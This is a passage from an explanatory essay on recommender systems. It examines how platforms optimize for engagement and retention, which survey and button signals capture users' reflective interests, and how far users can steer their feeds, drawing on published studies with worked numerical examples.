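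Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that companies such as Facebook keep a holdout group of users who receive none of the changes under test, so that they can measure the combined long-term effect of many experiments. Platforms could ask this group and other users how much of their time they regret, which would show whether years of optimization had made people better off. Data on visits alone can't show this.

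### Breaks that bring people back

A platform that wants to retain users may have a reason to interrupt them. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) models a user whose interest declines with use and recovers during breaks. Good recommendations bring the user back sooner, but only to the extent that interest remains. The model uses predator-prey equations from ecology, with visits as the predator and interest as the prey. Too many visits exhaust the user's interest, and visits then collapse until it recovers.

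Over time, the cycles settle down. Let x be the share of visits in which the platform offers content instead of a break. Interest, which lies between 0 and 1, settles at c/x, where c is how fast visits would die away without good content, divided by how strongly good content encourages them. The rate of visits settles at

R × (1 − c/x)/x

where R is how fast interest recovers, divided by how fast each item uses it up. Suppose c = 0.25 and R is 10 a day. Without breaks, the user's interest stays at 0.25 and they visit 7.5 times a day. If the platform suggests a break on half of the visits, interest rises to 0.5 and visits rise to 10 a day. Breaks increase visits in this way only if c is less than one half. If recommendations are weaker than that, a break just gives the user another reason not to return.

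In the example, the user sees content on only five of the ten visits, so visits rise by a third while the number of items falls by a third. A platform would therefore introduce the breaks if it maximized visits, but not if it maximized items watched. Saig and Rosenfeld's algorithm learns a schedule of breaks for each user. On behaviour simulated from two real datasets, it did much better than short-sighted alternatives and often nearly as well as the ideal schedule.

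When a recommender schedules breaks to maximize long-term engagement, the breaks are meant to keep the user interested in the platform. This may also benefit the user, since fewer items probably mean less unwanted viewing. But a user who is losing interest in a feed may be about to find something better to do, and well-timed breaks could prevent that.

### Retention as a target in recent systems

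Retention is difficult for a recommender to learn from directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) attributes this to return visits being rare, delayed and only partly caused by any one recommendation. The paper therefore looks for behaviour within a session that correlates with later returns. It studies people who were active on at most one day a week for two weeks and then on at least three days a week for the next two. Comparing people's behaviour with their own recent habits, it finds that one kind of exploration during a session correlates with returning sooner, and uses that exploration as a proxy for retention.

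This is a correlation, and someone starting a holiday might both explore more and return sooner whatever the feed showed. A recommender that learns from such a proxy for retention is also back to maximizing what people do during a session.

Pinterest used a more deliberate action, saving a post. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) links the posts that users save to their later visits, and ranks posts higher if people are likely to save them and come back to them. The paper reports that this increased active users by 0.1 percent on a part of the site that serves more than 500 million people. It justifies retention by its effect on growth and revenue, and doesn't report whether the extra users were glad they came back.

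In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users of a large video feed in 18 countries one of several questions after a video. One was how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it, and another was whether the video had been worth their time. A model using past behaviour and other information about users and videos correctly predicted whether users would come back the next day 78 percent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 percent, but adding the answer about whether the video was worth the time made no difference.

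This result weakens the hopeful argument, because "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to asking for the user's reflective judgement. If returning mainly reflected value, the answer should have helped. But the test covers only one video and one day, and the effect of value might build up over months, as it did with Facebook's notifications.

When Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers about returning to adjust the ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03 percent. "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percent and reported content by 1.4 percent, so users seemed to see less that they disliked. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish a longer-term benefit to users.

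Companies don't always distinguish users' benefit from their own. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) acknowledges that models trained only on engagement favour short-term value and miss people's true interests, which it calls important for the "long-term utility of the product".

*Long-Term User Value* (2025), a policy brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, sets a stricter standard. It defines long-term value by users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences and asks platforms to support their predictions with users' stated preferences rather than ambiguous behaviour. It also recommends independent surveys of regret as a check. The institute would conclude that a design is failing users if meaningful numbers of them regret their time on the platform or report losing control, even if they return every day.

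## Which signals capture reflective interest?

The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to check their predictions against what users say they want. Users express this by answering surveys, giving ratings, pressing buttons, following accounts and saving posts, and each of these measures something slightly different. Most of the signals come from a small minority of users, but a platform has to rank every item for everyone.

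### What each signal measures

An item survey is a question about one post or video, shown to a random sample of viewers. Facebook, for example, has asked whether a post was worth people's time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used item surveys. Random sampling is an advantage because a few heavy users produce most likes and comments, and creators can solicit likes but can't choose who gets a survey.

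Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports that questionnaires at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, appear on about 0.5 percent of video views and fewer than 2 percent of those get a response. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Answers also depend on wording, since people respond differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. Most people give a 4 or 5 on any five-point scale. Timing matters too. Kuaishou's question appears once someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, when the answer may still reflect impulsive enjoyment.

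A survey is worth running only where its answers differ from what people's behaviour suggests. Yet the engineers take it as a good sign that people who answered "satisfied" also liked and watched those videos more than usual.

Ratings are more common than survey answers but less common than views. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do but are still influenced by temptation. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, note that Netflix came to rely more on views than on ratings because it had so many more views.

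"Show me less" buttons give a strong negative signal, but on most platforms at most a few percent of users touch them. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Even so, when it added a model trained to predict dislikes to its ranking, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 percent. Organized groups can abuse these buttons to bury their opponents' posts, so some platforms limit how much any one user's reports count. The buttons are also a problem for present-biased users, because people press them when something annoys them, and a tempting video is rarely annoying while it plays.

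Following an account or saving a post is a choice about what to see later, which should make it more like picking next week's film than tonight's. Participants in the workshop thought these deliberate actions predicted retention better than quick ones. But they can mislead in two ways. First, pages can become popular by recycling content. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users, mainly by reposting copied content that had already done well. Second, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) finds that users change their behaviour to shape their future feeds. Someone may follow a science channel to get more science recommended, or avoid liking a gossip clip they enjoyed. That makes the behaviour more reflective, but harder to interpret without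 knowing what the user believes about the algorithm.

Platforms can also ask people what they would ideally want. This comes closest to the reflective system's judgement, but general statements may be a poor guide to particular items. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied how people judged responses from AI systems. A model that treated everyone alike put pairs of responses in the right order 65.8 percent of the time, and adding each person's stated priorities, in any of four ways, brought no detectable improvement. Adding feedback the same person gave in other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. These tests measured how well priorities predict what people reward on the spot, so they can't show that the priorities are wrong. A person's reactions might differ from their ideals because of present bias.

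Finally, a language model can judge how well an item fits what a user has asked for. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used one to score films against simulated requests, then trained a faster model on 220,000 of these examples. The model can score any item, so this signal isn't sparse. But each score is a guess about what a person who made that request would approve of, and a systematic error in the model would affect every user's ranking. Creators could also learn to write descriptions that the model scores highly, as sellers did in the shopping-agent experiments described earlier.

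### From a few answers to a ranking

When surveys cover only one view in 10,000, a platform trains a model to predict the answers for the rest. Meta did this for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. It asked random viewers how well a video matched their interests, then added a small model that estimates the chance of a favourable answer from the main system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like. According to the surveys, 48.3 percent of the videos that Meta's earlier rule of thumb had marked as interesting to a user really were. The new model raised that to 63.2 percent. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4 percent of the variation.

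If engineers train one model on clicks and survey answers together, the clicks dominate what it learns. The Kuaishou engineers therefore gave the answers a separate set of parameters that the click data can't change, and used those parameters to slightly adjust the main ranking.

The platform then blends the predicted answer, S, with its engagement prediction, E:

score = (1 − w) × E + w × S

Suppose a gossip clip has E = 0.6 and S = 0.3, and a science show has E = 0.4 and S = 0.7.

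| Weight w on the survey prediction | Gossip clip | Science show | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Gossip |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | Gossip |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Science |

The show ranks above the clip once w exceeds 1/3. A poor survey model raises this threshold, because a model that has learned little predicts close to the average answer for everything. If it predicted 0.45 for the clip and 0.55 for the show, the platform would have to raise w above 2/3 to put the show first.

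Bakhshi and colleagues avoided acting on weak predictions. Their system gives a video a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, demotes it if the chance is below 0.38, and does nothing in between. With the first set of predictions, it would demote the gossip clip and leave the science show alone.

### Anchoring value to one behaviour

Employees usually set the weights on clicks, likes and replies by A/B testing different combinations. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed deriving the weights from an anchor, a single behaviour whose meaning the designer trusts. They tested this on Twitter notifications that recommend tweets, using the "See less often" button as the anchor and assuming that nobody presses it for a notification they value. They thought favourites would make a worse anchor because people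 also use them to bookmark tweets or to end a conversation.

The goal is to estimate the probability that a user valued a notification, given what they did with it.

1. Twitter sent some notifications at random. Assume that users valued none of these, and that they clicked on 10 percent of them. So people click on 10 percent of the notifications they don't value.
2. Assume that users value half of the notifications chosen by the algorithm. Out of 1,000, they don't value 500, and they click on 50 of those anyway. If they click on 150 in total, the other 100 clicks were on notifications they valued, so a click means a 67 percent chance of value.
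3. Suppose people press "See less often" after 3 of the 150 clicks. All 3 must belong to the 50 unvalued notifications, so people press the button after 6 percent of unvalued clicks.
4. Now consider people who click and then reply. If only 0.6 percent of them press the button, about a tenth of them didn't value the notification, so a reply means a 90 percent chance of value.

With three days of data from millions of users, the estimated probability that a user wanted a tweet was 65 percent after a click, 77 percent after watching a video and 93 percent after a reply. These results depend on modeling the order of events correctly, because users often have to open a tweet to find out that they don't want it. When the researchers left this out of the model, the estimate for a click fell to 32 percent. That is below the 50 percent they had assumed for a notification in general, which would wrongly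 make a click a sign of dislike.

For tempting content, the second step is the weak point because it treats any clicks above the random level as evidence of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may increase them for reasons other than value, and temptation is an obvious one. The fourth step doesn't correct the error, because people who are hooked on a gossip clip don't ask to see less of it. The model estimated a 95 percent chance that users valued a tweet if they lingered on it for more than 12 seconds, a higher chance than if they replied, but tempting feeds also produce a lot of lingering. The researchers mainly checked that the model ranked the behaviours in a sensible order. They suggested comparing its estimates with surveys, which would be a much harder test.

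### Weights under noise and gaming

Milli, Pierson and Garg ask how a platform should weight several imperfect signals. In their model, two creators compete for the top place in one user's ranking, and one of them has the item that the user would value more on reflection. A signal is value-faithful to the extent that it scores the better item higher. It is noisy if the platform has little data to predict it from. The best weight for the user is proportional to

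value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

Suppose predicted survey answers have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.9, while predicted likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1. The model gives these chances of ranking the better item first.

| How the platform sets the weights | Survey | Likes | Better item first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 100% | 0% | 67% |
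| In proportion to value-faithfulness | 67% | 33% | 71% |
| Likes only | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Best weights | 18% | 82% | 79% |

The survey is twice as faithful to reflective interest as likes are, but it is noisy enough that its best weight is less than a fifth. A platform that ignored noise when setting the weights would do worse than one that used only likes. If collecting more answers reduced the survey's variance to 0.3, its best weight would rise to 40 percent, and the platform would rank the better item first 85 percent of the time.

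Creators can also raise a signal without improving the item, for example with a clickbait title. In the model this wastes the creators' time but doesn't hurt users, because both creators put in the same effort and the ranking stays the same. That result assumes manipulation leaves the item's value unchanged, whereas in the clickbait model described earlier, tricks made posts worse. Facebook's experience also points to harm. It once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, and its own research found that the heavy weight on "angry" led to more misinformation and toxicity.

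The researchers tested their formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They used the "love" reaction as their measure of value and scored the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. By this measure, their weights produced more value than either Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored noise. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources. This is good evidence for taking noise into account, but because people can "love" a post in a second, without reflection, it is weak evidence that the ranking served anyone's considered judgement.

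### Recommending for the ideal self

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested recommendations based on stated ideals. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and trained models to predict both answers from people's interest in reading or saving other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and then received one recommendation based on predicted actual preferences, predicted ideal preferences, or chance.

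Both kinds of personalized recommendation beat the random one on every measure. The table compares the two for the 2,504 participants for whom the models would have picked different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
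| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People given recommendations based on their ideal preferences were willing to pay about 19 percent more for the service. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal.

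Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen to. That makes the ratings comparable, but on a real platform people who don't click get nothing from the article. If a rating of 1 means no benefit, an ideal recommendation delivers an average of 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points of feeling better off, and an actual one delivers 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14, so the ideal recommendation's advantage nearly disappears. For time well spent, the actual recommendation comes out ahead, 1.49 to 1.30. This rough calculation leaves out whatever the non-readers would do instead, but the problem is the same as with the lecture that loses to a phone game. The experiment also used only one article, so it can't show whether people would keep using a service that recommended what they ideally wanted to read.

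### What platforms have disclosed

Platforms also use paid raters or automatic classifiers to score the quality of items, regardless of who is viewing them. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give these scores substantial weight and accept some short-term loss of engagement. Many participants had found that higher-quality items tended to have lower predicted engagement, especially for political and health content.

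The loss can reverse over time. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above a comparison group's after three months. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. In both cases, a test of a few weeks would have favoured the worse feed.

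The evidence on surveys is thinner. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others had models that didn't, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Facebook's 2020 test of a "worth your time" prediction in political ranking cut views of misinformation by 12 percent in 15 days. Broader measures hardly change. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with a major ranking change and a group that had gone six months without it.

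Removing engagement predictions altogether reduces use much more. In 2020, a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months.

### Field tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of survey-based ranking found no loss of engagement. In week-long tests in two parts of Kuaishou's service, the questionnaire model raised the share of "satisfied" answers by 0.93 and 0.53 percent, and watch time by 0.56 and 0.46 percent. In Meta's test of its Reels model on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. The 14-day test by Bakhshi and colleagues also slightly increased likes and reduced skipping.

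*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a correction for bias in satisfaction labels, which it tested for seven days on top of Kuaishou's model. It reports gains on all its measures of satisfaction, which are retention, time in the app, viewing, likes, follows, comments and shares. Because these also measure engagement, the test can't distinguish a more satisfied user from a more engaged one.

Selection may partly explain why these gains came without lost viewing, since companies have little reason to publish a model that lost them viewers. But if a feed became less tempting, sessions would get shorter unless better content made up the difference. Showing people videos that match their interests and fewer that they dislike raises both satisfaction and watch time, as happened here. That is a real benefit, but the surveys seem to pick up better matching more than protection from temptation.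 By contrast, when Khambatta and colleagues separated what people wanted from what they ideally wanted, clicks fell by 12 percentage points.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) showed 9,386 social media users either their platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives around the 2024 American election. Four of the alternatives aimed to reduce polarization. The study found significant effects on polarization, positive experiences and active time, and concluded that rankings can reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement. However, the researchers, rather than the users, decided what to improve.

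### Whose standard is it?

The paternalism objection is that adults' clicks on gossip are some evidence of what they want, and that a company treats them like children if it shows them less gossip because they ought to prefer science. The objection applies to any objective that overrides what people choose.

Khambatta and colleagues reply that users set the standard themselves. Most nudges need someone to decide what is best for people in general, whereas an algorithm can learn what each person ideally wants and help them live better by their own definition. A user whose ideal is more celebrity news would get more of it. Ranking by clicks isn't neutral either, since it favors the user's impulses.

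The reply works against the charge that designers are imposing their own tastes, but less well against the charge that they are deciding which of the user's own tastes to favor. Participants stated both their actual and their ideal preferences. They enjoyed the articles based on their actual preferences more, and it was the researchers who decided to call the ideal ones "better".

Companies also choose what to ask users, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, the users' answers lent legitimacy to a standard that Facebook already had.

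Most users never answer the questions, so a model predicts their answers from other people's. Someone who loves gossip clips even on reflection may see fewer of them because similar viewers said the clips weren't worth their time. The correlation between predictions and answers is 0.2, so this must happen often.

Survey answers also don't determine the weight w. In the example above, raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 changes whether the user sees gossip or science first, but a user who says the science show was worth their time hasn't said how much that should count against their clicks. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that there is no purely "bottom up" way to make such trade-offs, so designers must choose some overall measure of value. Platforms typically set the weights through A/B tests, so the choice again depends on engagement and retention. Carroll, Foote and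 colleagues suggest that a platform could let users set the weight themselves.

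## Can users steer the recommender themselves?

Users can influence a recommender without any special setting, because it learns from what they accept and refuse. They can turn down items they don't want to see again. But each refusal means giving something up now for a later benefit, and present-biased people handle that kind of trade badly.

### How often to refuse

Shirali models a session as a series of recommendations. For each one, the user's reflective system determines whether they accept it, and their impulsive system then determines how long they watch. The algorithm chooses recommendations to maximize viewing time, given how each type of user responds.

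Suppose a run of gossip clips holds a user for 10 steps on average, and a science show holds them for 4. If the user accepts gossip half the time, each gossip recommendation still brings an average of 5 steps, so the algorithm keeps recommending it. The algorithm switches to the science show only when the user accepts gossip less than 40 percent of the time, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. Users have to refuse more tempting items more often. If gossip held the user for 40 steps, they would have to refuse it more than 90 percent of the time.

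Suppose also that a run of gossip is worth 4 to the reflective system, however long it lasts, and the science show is worth 5. A user then gives up 4 with each refusal, so one who accepts gossip 30 percent of the time loses an average of 2.8 whenever it comes up.

### The critical horizon

Now suppose the algorithm recommends gossip first because most people like it, and people who prefer gossip never refuse it. A single refusal then shows that this user doesn't prefer gossip, and the algorithm recommends the science show from then on. The user loses 4 once and gains 1 on every later recommendation.

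Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the user cares about later recommendations. If they give each one a weight of γ relative to the one before, their effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.8, the horizon is five recommendations and the user is exactly indifferent. Accepting gossip every time is worth 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20, and refusing it once is worth 0.8 × 5/(1 − 0.8) = 20. In general, refusing pays only if the user's horizon is longer than

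value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

Users who look further ahead than this take a one-off loss to get the algorithm to serve their interests. The rest accept gossip every time and lose 1 on each recommendation throughout the session. Shirali describes them as aligned to the algorithm's objective.

The critical horizon is longest when the two items are close in value. If the reflective system got nothing from gossip, users would lose nothing by refusing it, and everyone would refuse. In this model, the users who get stuck with tempting content get some value from it, though less than they could get elsewhere.

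### Why other users matter

At the start of a session the algorithm can't tell users apart, so its first recommendation depends on the mix of users. Suppose some users always refuse gossip, and everyone accepts the science show. An algorithm that considered only the next recommendation would open with the show if at least 60 percent of users refused gossip. An algorithm that plans ahead would require a larger share, because opening with gossip also reveals who refuses it. If it gave each recommendation 0.9 times the weight of the one before, it would open with the show only if about 94 percent of users refused gossip.

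Users in a large enough group therefore never have to refuse anything, because the algorithm already expects them to refuse, but people with unusual tastes have to make the first refusal themselves.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, find that steering also burdens minority users. In their model, these users watch items of their favoured type even when they don't like them, and may avoid popular items they would enjoy, so that the platform doesn't classify them as mainstream. This hurts the rest of the minority too, because the platform adapts to the exaggerated pattern and becomes less likely to give the right recommendations to someone who behaves naturally.

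### A small click

Shirali then lets users make a small effort that the algorithm can observe, such as clicking a button that does nothing else for them. Without the button, the algorithm can't tell a user who accepts gossip from a gossip lover, so other users have to refuse gossip to stand out. With the button, they can accept gossip up to 40 percent of the time and click whenever gossip appears, and the algorithm recognizes them whether they accept or refuse. They then lose 2.4 plus the effort of the click on the first recommendation, instead of 4.

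The table shows the critical horizon when the better item is worth 5 and a click costs 0.1.

| Value of the tempting item | Horizon needed without the click | Horizon needed with the click |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 recommendations | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 6.6 |

The button helps less as clicking it takes more effort. In the second row, it stops helping once that effort reaches 1.6, so a platform that hides the button deep in a menu could cancel its benefit.

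Some of the assumptions in Shirali's model favor users. Users know what each item is worth to them, and their reflective system decides whether to accept each recommendation, which autoplay often prevents. The algorithm also learns about a user only from whether they accept an item. Real feeds also learn from watch time, which the impulsive system controls in this model.

### Do people try to steer?

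Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users in the winter of 2022–23, and nearly 60 percent said they did things to shape their future feed. For example, 21 percent deliberately watched the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17 percent used likes, follows and similar signals. One participant understood that the algorithm recommended certain videos because it took watching them as a sign of liking them, but still said, "I almost always get sucked into watching them". The participants were older than typical TikTok users, and they may have described their own behaviour too favourably.

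*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* reports stronger evidence, from an experiment in which 750 people used a music player built by the researchers. Participants who were told that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes pressed those buttons an average of 11.7 times in the test session, compared with 6.4 times for those told that it learned from listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also pressed the buttons more and skipped through songs faster than people who didn't. Participants over 35 adapted about as much as younger ones.

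But people who were told that listening time mattered didn't significantly change how long they listened on average. This isn't surprising, since a strategic listener would spend longer on some songs and less on others. The variation in listening time rose slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that people adjust their button presses, but only weak evidence that they adjust the time they spend, which is the signal that matters most for impulsive viewing.

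About 47 percent of participants described trying to influence the algorithms on platforms they used. Some used private browsing or kept several accounts. The figure is rough because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the written answers, and its results varied widely between runs.

Steering can also distort a platform's A/B tests. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry point out in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) that developers commonly assume people's reactions depend on what they see and not on the algorithm that chose it. If that is wrong, users who enjoy a new ranking less might click "like" more often to correct it, so it could get more likes than the old one.

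### Do the buttons work?

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested YouTube's controls with automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then repeatedly used one method to remove that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" on recommended videos worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Disliking the watched videos, deleting them from the watch history and watching neutral news were all less effective. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a video, but watching the topic hadn't changed those much either.

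In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44 percent didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who knew about it, 83 percent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5.

That rating is lukewarm for a button that removed 88 percent of recommendations on a topic. One likely reason is that the automated accounts never pressed "Not interested" and then watched a similar video an hour later, as a person might. An earlier field test by Mozilla included this sort of mixed behaviour. Its volunteers used a browser extension that pressed YouTube's buttons for them, and many found the controls ineffective.

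Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested what happens when a user starts behaving differently. They programmed automated TikTok accounts to show interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. In the cooking and betting groups, about 45 percent of the next 200 videos were on the group's topic. For accounts that skipped everything, 8.5 percent were about cooking and 1.5 percent about betting. The researchers then copied the accounts, so that copies with identical histories could behave differently.

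In a test with cooking accounts, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for copies of the accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for copies that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for copies that pressed "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share in the feed of an account with no history. Users can reach the button only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video, so many may never find it.

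Next, some of the copies that had been rejecting their topic for 200 videos started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the topic came back significantly more often for one of these copies than for a copy that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
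| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button protected accounts better than skipping did, but not reliably. TikTok has a reason to respond to renewed viewing, since people change their minds. But it can't tell from watch time alone whether someone has rediscovered cooking or is trying to stop gambling and watched a few betting videos on a bad evening. The person trying to stop gambling would want their earlier request to count for more than those views.

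### Asking in plain language

A "Not interested" button only lets users reject items the feed has already shown, while language models let them describe what they want. CTRL-Rec, a system by Carroll and colleagues, scores films against written requests. These can range from "Movies with a green ogre" to a standing instruction not to show political content after 8 p.m. Most similar tools re-rank a small set of items that the platform has already picked, which doesn't help if none of them fit. CTRL-Rec can search the whole catalogue because it prepares its description of each film in advance and needs only one quick computation for each new request.

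Carroll and colleagues tested it with 19 users of Letterboxd, a website where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and another eight with the same filters plus a box for written requests. Ratings were on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
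| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Share of films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Share of films already seen | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not significant. The participants were film enthusiasts, some of them personal contacts of the researchers, and they did not have to watch any films. The system gave written requests 99.5 percent of the weight and past behaviour almost none, so the study provides little evidence on how to balance the two.

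Other recent tools take a similar approach. Carroll and colleagues describe one by Malki and colleagues (2025) that uses language models to build custom feeds on Bluesky. Malki and colleagues recommend letting people adjust a feed while using it, so that they don't have to build it separately beforehand. That is more convenient, but it could be a mistake for present-biased users, who are more likely to ask for gossip in the middle of a session than beforehand.

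### Would people use the controls when it matters?

Shirali's users may be short-sighted, but they discount the future at a steady rate and so never break their own plans. Present bias makes steering harder. Suppose a user gives everything after the current item half its true weight (β = 0.5) and doesn't otherwise discount the future. By refusing gossip now instead of at the next recommendation, the user loses 4 immediately but gets the science show one recommendation sooner. That gain is worth 5 later but feels like 2.5 now, so the user accepts the gossip and plans to refuse next time, when the same reasoning applies. A naive user could go on like this for the whole session, however far ahead they look.

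A button that works even after the user has watched the video avoids this trap. If pressing it takes effort worth 0.1, putting it off saves 0.1 now but loses about 1 later, which feels like 0.5, so even a naive user should press it immediately. TikTok's "Not interested" button seems to work like this. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, the accounts watched each video on the topic before marking it "Not interested", and the topic still largely disappeared.

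But the reflective system has to be in control long enough to press the button, and, as noted earlier, people rarely press such buttons unless something annoys them. A standing request is more promising because people can write it when they aren't tempted. It would also help naive users, who see no need for a screen-time limit but may still be happy to ask for more science content.

A standing request works only if the user leaves it in place, and someone who asked for no gossip after 8 p.m. can delete the request at midnight. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, changes to limits took effect only the next day, and a recommender could delay changes to requests in the same way. No study described here has tested such a delay, or followed people's use of written requests for more than a few minutes. The Letterboxd participants were choosing films to watch later, so nothing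 in the experiment tempted them to abandon their requests.

Some tools for steering could make self-control harder. Haupt and colleagues suggest an automatic private mode, in which a platform promises not to learn from certain viewing, so that people needn't distort their behaviour to protect their feeds. When they asked TikTok users how they would use a private mode, about 30 percent said they would watch more kinds of content, including things they now avoid so as not to "clog" their feed. Most of that may be harmless curiosity. But a person who watches too much gossip has a reason to skip it tonight if watching it would fill tomorrow's feed with more, and a private mode would remove that reason.
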